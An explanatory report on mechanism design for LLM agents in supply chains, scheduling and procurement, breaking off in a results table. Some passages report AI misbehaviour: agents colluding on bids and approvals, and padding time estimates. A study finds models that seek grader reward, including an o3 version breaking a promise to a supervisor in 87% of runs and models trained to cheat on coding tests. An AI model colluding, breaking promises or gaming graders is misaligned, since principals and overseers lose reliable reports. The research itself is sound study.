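# Incentive-compatible protocols for LLM agents in supply chains, scheduling and markets

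## LLM agents in operations and the meaning of incentive compatibility

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions on someone's behalf. In operations, these actions are mostly orders, bids and messages to other firms. The principal is the person, firm or department whose interests the agent should serve. When agents with different principals deal with one another, the result depends partly on how capable they are and partly on the protocol, the rules for which messages agents may send, in what order, and with what consequences. Loosely, a protocol is incentive-compatible if an agent serves its principal best by honestly reporting what it knows. Economists developed most of the theory between the 1960s and the 1980s with people and firms in mind, and it applies to software only to the extent that the software behaves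 as the theory assumes.

### A workflow and how it can fail

Suppliers and retailers can each use LLM agents, as in this example of a retailer that sells bottled drinks. Every Monday the retailer's ordering agent reads the sales records, forecasts demand for the coming weeks and sends the supplier a forecast, followed some days later by a firm order. The supplier's agent has to set capacity (shifts, bottles, syrup) before the firm order arrives. A scheduling agent assigns jobs to production lines and trucks, using time estimates from the agents that run them. A checking agent compares deliveries and invoices with what the other agents committed to and passes anything unusual to a person. Each agent has information the others lack. The retailer's agent has the plans for next month's promotion, the supplier's agent has the supplier's real costs, and the agent on each line has data on how long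 a job takes there.

The obvious danger is misreporting, where an agent's report differs from what it knows or believes. The retailer loses sales if the supplier reserves too little capacity, but the supplier bears the cost of reserving too much, so the retailer's agent gains by inflating its forecast. A supplier's agent that expects inflation will discount every forecast it receives, including those that aren't inflated.

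Agents collude when they gain together by harming customers or a principal, or by breaking a rule they were told to follow. Two carriers' agents that bid each week for the same delivery routes can take turns winning, with the other bidding too high to win. An agent that checks deliveries can approve another agent's late ones if that agent returns the favor.

The bullwhip effect, in which orders become more variable at each stage up a supply chain, can arise even when every agent acts in good faith. Suppose every agent aims to hold three weeks of expected demand in stock and uses the latest week's demand as its forecast. Sales have run at 100 cases a week and rise to 110. The retailer's agent must replace the 110 cases it sold and raise its stock from 300 to 330, so it orders 140. The supplier's agent now sees demand of 140, so it must replace 140 cases and raise its own stock from 300 to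 420, and it orders 260 from the bottling plant. A 10% rise in sales has become a 160% rise in orders two steps up the chain. If sales then stay at 110, the supplier's agent orders only 20 the week after. These swings occur because each agent forecasts from the orders it receives instead of from what customers buy. Every message was true, so paying agents to be honest would change nothing. LLM agents add a variant, the agent bullwhip, in which repeated runs of the same agents under the same demand diverge.

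### Negotiating and ordering agents in 2026

Firms already use agents for parts of this workflow. Walmart's use of Pactum, a company that sells negotiating agents, is among the better documented cases. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that the agents handle Walmart's discussions with suppliers about payment terms and price discounts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, say the deployment covers tail spend, the many small purchases that buying departments rarely have time to negotiate, and reaches thousands of suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) also names Maersk and Vodafone and describes the contracts as binding. Pactum reports that it has more than 50 large customers, and that Honeywell has completed over 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. These figures come from the vendor, and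 the improvement for buyers may just reflect worse terms for their suppliers.

Ordering agents have a shorter record. Andon Labs, which began with an AI-run vending machine in the office of the AI developer Anthropic, now runs shops and cafés where a lead agent directs sub-agents for procurement, logistics and customer messages. This description comes from *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a report on the chief executive's appearance at a business conference in June. The article also recounts a trial in which about 25 journalists sent requests to Vendo, one of the company's agents. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they had not been, and then ordered everything the night before the event. It had nothing to gain from the false records, which look like simple errors. A checking agent might catch such errors, but no reward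 scheme is likely to prevent them.

Anthropic has also tested agents on both sides of a market. In a one-week experiment in December 2025, agents built on its Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents haggled in ordinary language with no set negotiation protocol. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one and bought it for $2.45 less. People with the weaker agent did not notice that they had done worse.

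### Private information, utility and honest reports

Private information is anything relevant to the decision that one agent knows and the others do not, such as a cost, a forecast or the most its principal would pay. Write θᵢ for the private information of agent i and rᵢ for what it reports. A mechanism is the part of a protocol that turns the reports into an allocation x, which settles who gets or does what, and a transfer tᵢ to each agent. The transfer is positive when the agent receives money and negative when it pays. The agent's utility is then

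uᵢ = vᵢ(x, θᵢ) + tᵢ

where vᵢ is the value of the allocation to its principal, in money. The formula treats a dollar as worth the same whatever the allocation, so it fits badly where an agent has a hard spending cap. It also takes for granted that the agent pursues its principal's utility, which is an assumption about the model and its instructions.

A mechanism is incentive-compatible in dominant strategies, or strategy-proof, when honesty is at least as good as any other report whatever the others report. With r₋ᵢ standing for the reports of everyone except i, the condition is

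vᵢ(x(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ), θᵢ) + tᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(x(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ), θᵢ) + tᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)

for every θᵢ, every rᵢ and every r₋ᵢ. On the left the agent reports the truth; on the right it reports something else, while its actual value still depends on θᵢ. Bayesian incentive compatibility asks for less. The inequality has to hold only on average, when the other agents report honestly and agent i weighs their possible private information by its own beliefs. That makes the guarantee depend on those beliefs, and a deployer seldom knows what another firm has told its agent about the market. Where a strategy-proof rule exists, it is usually the safer choice for LLM agents.

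Besides honest reports, a designer wants individual rationality, efficiency and budget balance. A mechanism is individually rational if it leaves each party at least as well off as if it had not taken part. Without this property, firms stay away or their agents agree to contracts they should reject. In Liang and Xu's simulated supply negotiations, the weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time. An allocation is efficient if no other allocation gives a higher total of the values vᵢ. Transfers cancel out of that total because one party's payment is another's receipt. Budget balance means that the transfers sum to zero over all parties, so the mechanism needs no subsidy and leaves no surplus. A weaker version only forbids a deficit.

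### The second-price auction

Suppose a supplier has one spare production slot and three retailers' agents want it. The slot is worth $90,000 to agent A's principal, $65,000 to agent B's and $40,000 to agent C's. If it stays empty, it is worth nothing to the supplier. Each agent submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analyzed this rule in 1961.

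If all three bid their values, A wins, pays 65 and gains 25, while B and C pay nothing and gain nothing.

If B overbids at 95, it wins the slot but must pay A's bid of 90 for something worth 65 to B, a loss of 25. If B overbids at 80, it still loses to A and its payoff does not change. If A underbids at 60, hoping for a lower price, B wins with its bid of 65 and A gives up a gain of 25. If A underbids at 70, it still wins and pays the same price of 65, because A's own bid never sets what A pays.

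If an agent values the slot at v and the highest bid among the others is m, winning is worth v − m and losing is worth 0, so the agent wants to win when v is above m and lose when v is below it. Bidding v achieves this whatever m is, and no other bid can do better, so the rule is strategy-proof. It is also individually rational for an honest bidder, efficient because the slot goes to the agent with the highest value, and budget-balanced if the supplier's receipt of 65 is counted. Under the more familiar rule that the winner pays its own bid, A would gain nothing by bidding its value of 90, so it would try to guess a figure just above 65. Such guessing rewards the more skilled agent, much as haggling did in Anthropic's marketplace.

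The guarantee covers only one agent acting alone. If A's agent pays B's agent to stay out, the price falls to 40 and A's gain rises from 25 to 50, which gives the two an extra 25 to share at the supplier's expense. The guarantee also concerns what an agent should bid, which may differ from what an LLM agent does bid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) ran thirty auctions per model and found that one model bid its exact value every time, while another did so in 3.3% of trials.

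Incentive compatibility often depends on payments. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, when agents may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order and the rule uses no payments, the only strategy-proof rules under which every outcome can occur are those that let one agent dictate the result. This result doesn't apply to auctions, where each agent is assumed to care only about its own allocation and payment, so not every ranking of outcomes is possible.

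### The revelation principle

A designer could compare endless protocols, including rounds of offers, menus of contracts and free conversation. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, which only ask each agent to report its private information. Any outcome that some mechanism produces in equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own strategy, can also be produced by a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

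The proof constructs a direct mechanism that simulates the original one. Suppose the original mechanism has an equilibrium in which agent i, with private information θᵢ, uses the message or plan of messages sᵢ(θᵢ). The direct mechanism is a program that collects a report rᵢ from each agent, computes sᵢ(rᵢ) and feeds the results into the original mechanism, so honest reports produce the original outcome. If agent i could gain by reporting some false θ′, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by playing sᵢ(θ′) instead of sᵢ(θᵢ), and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. The direct mechanism is therefore strategy-proof if the original strategies were dominant, and Bayesian incentive compatible if they formed a Bayesian equilibrium.

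One example is an auction in which the winner pays its own bid. If there are two bidders, whose values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, each bids half its value in equilibrium. In the direct version, the bidders report their values, and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of what it reported. An agent with value v that reports r wins with probability r/100, so its expected gain is (r/100)(v − r/2), which is largest when r = v. An agent with value 90 gains 40.5 on average by reporting truthfully and 38.5 by reporting 70. The guarantee is only Bayesian, so if that agent learned that its rival had reported 20, it would report 21 and pay 10.5 instead of 45.

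The principle is most useful for proving impossibility. If no honest direct mechanism achieves a goal, no form of negotiation achieves it in equilibrium. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used this in 1983 to show that when a buyer and a seller each privately know their own value, and the possible values overlap, no mechanism can be efficient, individually rational and Bayesian incentive-compatible without an outside subsidy. So some worthwhile deals between self-interested agents will fall through, however good the models are.

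The principle guarantees less in practical design. The direct mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes. It also needs an operator that follows its own rules. If the supplier in the auction above could read the sealed bids, it might invent a bid of 89 and collect 89 instead of 65. The participants also have to find the honest equilibrium. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that LLM agents were more truthful than human subjects under comparable rules, but that one strategy-proof rule did not always produce more honest reports than a rule that was not strategy-proof.

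### What MCP and A2A leave open

Agents now use two open standards for much of their communication with the systems around them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. In the drinks example, the retailer's agent would use it to query the stock database. The request names a tool and supplies arguments, such as a product code, and the server returns a result. In the current version, released on July 28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request also includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so that any copy of the server can answer it.

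Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects independent agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes it in terms of four objects. An Agent Card is a file that describes who an agent is, what it can do, and how to reach it and log in. A Message carries text, files or structured data. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, input required, completed or rejected. An Artifact is whatever the task produces. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and in August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that over 150 organizations support A2A and lists supply chains among its production uses.

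Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, use a restaurant's urgent order to show how MCP and A2A work together. The manager's agent reads the inventory through MCP, then requests prices and delivery times from suppliers' agents through A2A. A supplier's agent may offer a substitute. Separate commerce standards handle checkout and proof that someone authorized the payment.

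A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client does not see its tools, memory, model or plan. This suits firms that keep internal information from their customers, but it also guarantees that each side holds private information. A cryptographic signature on an Agent Card lets a client confirm that nobody has altered the card, but it cannot show that a supplier has room for 800 cases when its agent reports 500. Albayaydh and Zhao write that the standards cover transport and discovery but contain nothing that makes a negotiation efficient, individually rational or strategy-proof, in the senses defined above.

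A general message standard like A2A could hardly set a pricing rule, since no single rule suits every trade. Deployers have to choose their own, and they can add it through extensions, which an agent declares in its card. Extensions may add structured data, new methods or further conditions on a task's states. A sealed-bid auction, for example, could be an extension with a field for the bid, a deadline and a payment rule. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a further layer that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before it reaches the other side. Such a filter can stop a late bid or an offer out of turn. However, it cannot detect when an agent bids 60 though its principal would have paid 90, so the payment rule still has to make honest bidding the profitable choice.

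## Working out which agents gain from a false report

A payment rule takes work to design and run, and that work is wasted where no agent gains by lying. Before choosing a mechanism, a deployer should estimate, for each report in the workflow, how much the agent sending it would gain by lying. If the agent would gain nothing, a plain instruction or a check of the logs may be enough.

### From a list of reports to a remedy

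The list starts with every message that someone else acts on, including an agent's stated confidence in its own answer. Beside each message the deployer writes the decision it moves and the party whose profit, budget or score depends on that decision. Then comes the arithmetic. If the other agents report honestly, agent i's gain from reporting r instead of its true information θᵢ is

gᵢ(r) = E[uᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ)] − E[uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)]

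where θ₋ᵢ stands for the others' honest reports and E is the average over everything agent i does not know. The largest gain over all possible r is the agent's expected regret from being honest. If it is above zero, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If it is zero, the protocol can still fail, because the calculation leaves out collusion and replies to other agents' lies.

The deployer also notes when the truth comes out, since a fact that appears only after the decision can support a later charge but cannot correct the decision itself. For the bottled-drinks workflow, the list might look like this:

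| Report | Decision it moves | Who gains if it is false | When the truth appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's forecast | Capacity the supplier reserves | Retailer, if the forecast is too high | With the firm order, though demand may have changed |
| Supplier's free capacity | Where the retailer places its order | Supplier, if it overstates | At delivery |
| Line's time estimate | Hours the scheduler reserves | Line, if it pays for lateness | When the job ends |
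| Carrier's stated cost | Who gets the route, and the price | Carrier, if it is paid what it states | Perhaps never |
| Checker's approval | Whether the retailer pays | Supplier, and the checker if it gets a favor in return | When someone recounts the stock |

A diagram helps with larger workflows. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) identifies what an agent has an incentive to control by using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and one node is the agent's payoff. For the line's agent, the arrows lead from the estimate to the reserved hours, then to lateness, then to the penalty. If the deployer breaks that chain anywhere, this motive for a false estimate disappears. The arrows have to show real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that fit the same probabilities, only one of which shows the incentives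 correctly.

### A padded time estimate

Suppose the line's agent expects a job to take 4 hours. If it reports 4 and the scheduler reserves that time, the job has a 0.4 chance of finishing late, and a late finish carries a penalty of 30 for the agent. If the agent reports 6, the chance falls to 0.1. Its expected penalty drops from 12 to 3, so it gains 9. The workflow loses two machine hours that were worth 40 to other jobs. Even if the penalty equals the harm from lateness, so that the false report prevents an expected harm of 9, the workflow is 31 worse off.

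*A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* (2024) reports that people also ask for more time than they need, because schedulers at large computing centers cancel jobs that run past the requested time. The schedulers use these requests to fit short jobs into gaps. Cochard and Simon (2026), in *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset*, describe a French physics center that kills jobs at their time or memory limit. Of nearly 45 million jobs, only 1.2% ran out of time. On the main group of machines, jobs reserved 95% of the memory and used 50%. The operators therefore let jobs reserve about 30% more memory than the machines have. This recovers some of the wasted memory, but the system occasionally kills and restarts a job that stayed within its request, so overstated requests also harm some users who asked for the right amount.

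The line's log shows how long each job took, but one short job is weak evidence that the agent padded its estimate, because this job had a 60% chance of finishing within 4 hours. Over ten such jobs, an agent would have about four overruns if its estimates were honest and about one if they were padded. An honest agent would have only about a 5% chance of one or fewer overruns.

An agent that consistently gives high estimates may not be trying to gain from them. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to predict their own running times, and the predictions tended to be too high although the agents had no evident reason to pad them. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a language model observes tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), not elapsed time. Logged hours can also mislead. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work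 for a set period, and in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, it slept after it had apparently finished the work. A useful log therefore records what the agent did as well as how long it took.

The simplest remedy is for the scheduler to estimate a job's length from past logs instead of asking the agent, if the logs predict it about as well as the agent does. The deployer can also easily instruct the agent to give its best estimate and leave the safety margin to the scheduler. This works only if the agent prioritizes the instruction over avoiding the penalty.

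A transfer that charges the agent more than 4.5 per reserved hour makes this padding unprofitable. A charge of 20, the value of a machine hour, is better because it also allows for cases where extra time is worth having. If lateness really cost 150, the two extra hours would save 45 and cost 40, so the agent should book them.

The deployer can also change the rule. Dropping the lateness penalty removes the reason to pad, but it also removes a reason to finish on time. Releasing unused hours to the next job reduces the loss of 40 but doesn't change the agent's gain of 9.

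A random audit with a fine can deter false reports when claims are plainly true or false, such as whether a pallet arrived. The chance of an audit times the fine must exceed the gain from a false report. If the gain is 9 and one claim in ten is audited, the fine must exceed 90. It must also be hard to predict which claims will be audited. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, treats predictable audits as equivalent to no audits when an agent is gaming them.

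### One owner or several

Whether the 9 is a real gain depends on who owns the line. If one company owns both the line and the scheduler, the penalty is an internal accounting entry that the company added to the agent's score and can remove. The company can also read the agent's prompt and logs, and instruct every agent to minimize total cost. Padding here is either an error or a side effect of the company's own scoring.

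If the line belongs to a contract bottler, the penalty is money, and the bottler's agent serves its principal by padding. The drinks company cannot edit that agent's prompt and can see only the logs that the contract lets it see. It is left mostly with transfers and rules, which need the bottler's agreement. The bottler may refuse a charge of 20 an hour unless the price of the job rises to match.

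Departments with separate budgets fall in between. They share an owner, but a line manager whose bonus depends on punctuality has much the same reason as an outside bottler to write a prompt that favors padding.

### The principal-agent argument

Agents with the same owner may still have reason to report falsely. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the economics of delegation applies even when a supervising agent hands tasks to sub-agents within one system. A principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates to a party that knows more than they do and may have different goals. That party may hide information, as the padding agent does, or hide its actions, as when an agent skips a stock count and reports it done.

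The argument starts with the fact that each sub-agent reads documents and tool results that the supervisor does not. Passing everything up would be expensive, could exceed the amount of text the supervisor can process, and would defeat the purpose of delegating. Some of a model's computation is also unreadable, so the supervisor always lacks some relevant information. If the sub-agent's goals also differ from the supervisor's, the result will fall short of what the supervisor intended, and the designer has to restrict the possible outcomes or change the payoffs.

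The claim about information is hard to dispute, but the claim about goals is less well supported for ordinary operations. Much of the evidence Rauba and colleagues cite comes from tests in which a model faces its own replacement or a conflict of goals, and a scheduling agent seldom faces either.

A more basic objection is that LLMs may not maximize anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, note that a language model before reinforcement learning is a dynamical system, producing one step after another, and that developers have to train it to act as an optimizer. They ran models many times on the same questions and split the errors into bias, where a model keeps making the same mistake, and variance, where its answers differ from run to run. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted.

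An agent that pads says 6 hours every time, while an erratic one says 3 and then 7. A deployer can correct the padding with a charge, but a charge will not do much to reduce the scatter. Averaging several answers will, and Hägele and colleagues found that it cut variance in proportion to the number of answers.

Rauba and colleagues reply that utility maximization is a simplification for people too, and that it suits LLM agents better because developers train them to optimize objective functions. But training a model to score well does not make it pursue the profit of whichever firm later deploys it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence of consistency. It tested choices that depend on an unknown yes-or-no fact, and for the most capable models, a single belief was enough to reconstruct behavior across 16 prompts with high accuracy. That makes it reasonable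 to treat strong models as having stable beliefs, at least in simple decisions, but it does not show what they are trying to achieve.

### What gives an LLM agent an objective

The most obvious source is the prompt, which can state a payoff or make an agent more patient in bargaining. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models follow a stated payoff. An agent could keep a local reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a cost k to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent's decision. Helping made the team succeed, and the agent received a share α of the credit. With the values used, helping changed the agent's own payoff by

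α − 0.35 − k

so a self-interested agent should help only when α exceeds 0.35 + k. Over nine values of k, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched within 0.013 of that point on average. Claude Opus 4.8 came within 0.030, though it still helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping lowered its payoff. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of them, despite answering every question about the payoffs correctly. Its explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

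The result also depended on the setting. When both agents played the full game without scripted partners, Fable 5 acquired the information in 55.6% of episodes when it was free and in 5.6% when it cost 0.15. A deployer should therefore measure an agent's response to payoffs inside the protocol it will actually use. Malenfant's game tests whether an agent helps another at its own expense, not whether it lies, so a model that follows its payoff in this game might still refuse to misreport.

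Credits from the platform are another possible source. Su argues that a credit is a real incentive only if the principal can set it, the agent can see it before acting, it depends on a verified outcome, and it changes what the agent can do or receives. In 240 runs with two models, Su told some agents that their bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the same model and computing budget, agents succeeded on 86.7% of tasks with the message and 90.0% without it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). This is weak evidence that such messages fail, because no bonus existed and success was already at 100% on three of the four task types. On the fourth, scheduling, a larger model with more computing and a second attempt raised success from 60% to 100%. This shows that the extra resources help, but not that an agent will work to earn them. In the padding case, a charge in credits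 would likewise have no effect unless the agent's instructions gave it a reason to save credits or a hard budget limited how many it could spend.

The third source is training, which the deployer controls least. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what it predicts a grader will reward, even against the wishes of its users or developer. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell such a model from one that follows the developer's wishes.

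Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, exposed the difference by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents the grader preferred a certain coding style, f, and another party, such as users, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure was

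grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f)

The opposed preferences matter because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applied this method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. For each version, the researchers fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of six pairings of these parties, three coding styles and two directions, and ran them on 14 coding evaluations. The gap in the grader's favor grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

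They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in 9% when they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The early version broke its promise in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

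To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence of growth during training comes from one run and mostly short programming tasks, and the o3 versions had no safety training. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how often a deployed ordering agent would lie, but they show that a model can respond to a scoring rule its deployer never wrote. A deployer could test for this by telling an agent that nobody scores punctuality and checking whether its time estimates fall. But Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a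 capable model may take such a statement for a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. If the estimates stay the same, the agent may still be padding them for a grader it believes is there.

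## Setting supply contracts and letting agents negotiate them

Agents that always report truthfully can still do badly for the firms they serve if the contract between those firms rewards the wrong order quantity. Under the most common kind of supply contract, an ordering agent that maximizes its own principal's profit buys less than would be best for the firms together. Better contracts exist, and firms have begun to let agents negotiate their terms.

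### The newsvendor problem

Suppose the drinks retailer must order a festival drink before the season starts and cannot reorder. Each case sells for p = 10, and unsold cases are worthless. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who buys the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q. If the retailer has already ordered q cases, one more will sell with probability 1 − F(q), and it costs the wholesale price w either way. The retailer should add cases until the expected revenue from the next one equals its cost:

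p(1 − F(q)) = w, so F(q) = (p − w)/p

If w = 6 and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, then F(q) = q/100 and the retailer orders 40 cases. Each case costs the supplier c = 2 to make. A single company that owned both firms would apply the same rule with a cost of 2 instead of 6, and would stock 80 cases.

If the retailer orders q cases, expected sales are q − q²/200, which is 32 for an order of 40 and 48 for an order of 80. With an order of 40, the retailer earns 10 × 32 − 6 × 40 = 80 and the supplier earns 4 × 40 = 160, for a total of 240. With an order of 80, the two together would earn 10 × 48 − 2 × 80 = 320. They earn 80 less than that because the retailer treats the supplier's margin of 4 per case as a cost, although it is only a payment from one firm to the other.

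The supplier could get an order of 80 by cutting its price to 2, but it would then earn nothing. At a wholesale price w, the retailer orders 100 − 10w, so the supplier earns (w − 2)(100 − 10w), which is largest at w = 6. Cachon (2003), in *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts*, calculates the lost profit for a family of demand distributions. When the supplier chose its best price, the two firms made between 74% and 79% of the maximum possible profit. The supplier's share of that profit rose from 55% to 81% as demand became more predictable. Plain wholesale prices are still common, partly because they need only one payment and no checks afterwards.

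### Contracts that restore the larger order

Under a buyback contract, the supplier pays the retailer b for each unsold case. With w = 6 and b = 5, an unsold case costs the retailer 1 instead of 6, so the rule becomes

F(q) = (p − w)/(p − b) = 4/5

and the retailer orders 80. On average 32 cases stay unsold. The retailer earns 480 − 480 + 160 = 160, and the supplier earns 320 − 160 = 160. Such a contract coordinates the supply chain, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from the order that maximizes their joint profit.

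The supplier also earned 160 without the buyback, so these terms hand the whole gain to the retailer and give the supplier no reason to offer them. Other terms divide it differently. In this example, for any λ between 0 and 1, the terms

b = (1 − λ)p and w = λc + (1 − λ)p

give the retailer a fraction λ of the joint profit and leave its best order at 80. With λ = 3/8, the wholesale price is 7 and the buyback 6.25. The retailer then earns 120 and the supplier 200, so each is 40 better off than under the plain wholesale price.

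The agents have to adjust the wholesale price and the buyback together. If they fixed the wholesale price at 6 and only then discussed the buyback, the supplier would want a buyback of 3.33, which leads to an order of 60, and the retailer would want 6, which leads to an order of 100. Joint profit is 300 in both cases. Cachon therefore advises managers never to settle one term before they start negotiating the other.

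Several other contracts lead to the same order and, with suitable terms, the same even split. Under revenue sharing, the retailer pays a low price per case and gives the supplier part of its revenue. Under quantity flexibility, the supplier refunds the full price of unsold cases, but only up to a set fraction of the order. A quantity discount lowers the price per case as the order grows.

| Contract | Terms that give an order of 80 and 160 to each firm | What someone has to verify |
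|---|---|---|
| Buyback | 6 per case, 5 back for each unsold case | Unsold cases |
| Revenue sharing | 1 per case and half of all revenue | Sales revenue |
| Quantity flexibility | 6 per case, 6 back for each unsold case on up to 59% of the order | Unsold cases up to the limit, and full delivery |
| Quantity discount | 6 − q/40 per case on an order of q | Cases delivered |

The contracts require different facts to be verified, so different false reports are profitable. Under the buyback, the retailer gains 5 for each sold case that its agent reports as unsold. Under revenue sharing, it gains 5 for each sale that its agent hides. Shipping the leftovers back prevents false buyback claims but adds freight costs. To detect hidden sales, the supplier needs access to the retailer's sales records. Cachon shows that under quantity flexibility, for some demand distributions, the supplier gains by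 delivering less than the full order. Under the buyback and revenue-sharing terms above, each firm earns a fixed share of joint profit, so the supplier also wants to deliver all 80 cases.

A quantity discount may suit agents that don't trust each other because it requires no reports after delivery, but it leaves the retailer with all the risk of unsold stock. The supplier also has to know the demand distribution to write the price schedule. The buyback formula contains only the retail price and the production cost, so a supplier can offer coordinating buyback terms without seeing the retailer's forecast. It may still need an honest forecast to plan capacity, which calls for other contracts.

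Buybacks and revenue sharing stop being equivalent when the retailer's agent also sets the retail price. Under revenue sharing, the retailer keeps half the revenue at any price, so it still wants the price that is best for both firms. Under the buyback, it has a reason to set the price too high, because the supplier refunds 5 on every case that the higher price leaves unsold.

A generous buyback also exposes the supplier to the other agent's mistakes. If the retailer's agent enters 800 instead of 80, each firm loses 550 on average. Cachon points out that a supplier allowed to ship less than the order can correct such an error by sending 80, but it cannot correct an order that is too small.

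### Bargaining over private costs

All of these terms assume that both firms know the supplier's cost. Suppose they have agreed to split the profit equally, and the supplier's agent reports a cost of 3 when the true cost is 2. The formula gives a wholesale price of 6.5 and a buyback of 5, and the retailer orders 70. Joint profit falls only from 320 to 315, but the supplier's profit rises from 160 to 192.5. The contract that stopped the retailer from ordering too little therefore gives the supplier a reason to overstate its cost.

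When both sides have private information, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out a complete solution without an outside subsidy. Suppose a supplier's cost for a custom batch and a retailer's value for it are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Under an efficient protocol, the two trade whenever the value exceeds the cost. A protocol can achieve this with honest reports if, in each trade, the retailer pays the supplier's reported cost and the supplier receives the retailer's reported value. As in the second-price auction, neither agent's report affects its own price. But if the value is 60 and the cost is 40, the retailer pays 40 and the supplier receives 60, so an outsider has to supply the other 20. The subsidy averages 16.7 per meeting, as much as the average gain from trade.

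Entry fees cannot recover that money. A retailer with a value of 0 or a supplier with a cost of 100 never trades, so either would refuse any fee. A fee that rose with the reported value would give retailers a reason to understate it. The general proof uses the fact that every efficient, Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism gives an agent the same expected gain as this one, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the agent's private information. Any such mechanism that everyone is willing to join therefore needs at least the same subsidy.

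Without a subsidy, the best mechanism for this example trades only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains. A simple protocol can match this result. The retailer and supplier each name a price in secret, and they trade at the midpoint if the retailer's price is higher. In the best equilibrium, a retailer with a value of 60 offers 48.3 and a supplier with a cost of 40 asks for 51.7, so they miss a deal worth 20.

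### Nine models against an equilibrium

The theorem applies only when the parties are unsure whether a trade is worthwhile. In many supply negotiations, they know that it is but are unsure of its size. Liang and Xu tested LLM agents in this easier case. In theory, the agents can realize almost all of the profit there, so any large shortfall comes from how they bargain.

In their game, a seller with a unit cost of 30 faces a buyer that resells at 60. The two alternate offers for up to ten rounds. Each offer specifies a quantity and a total payment, and may include a message. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 or 40 units, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Under the newsvendor rule, the efficient order equals average demand. A high-demand buyer has a reason to pose as a low-demand one, because a seller that knows there is more profit to share will ask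 for more.

The agents received all the payoff formulas but no advice on what to offer. To make delay costly, the researchers multiplied each side's profit by a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9 for every round after the first. They compared the outcomes with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts optimally at every step given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers.

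The 9,840 negotiations involved nine models released in 2024 and 2025: a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the core experiment of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Models | Agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible profit | Same, after discounting | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
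| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
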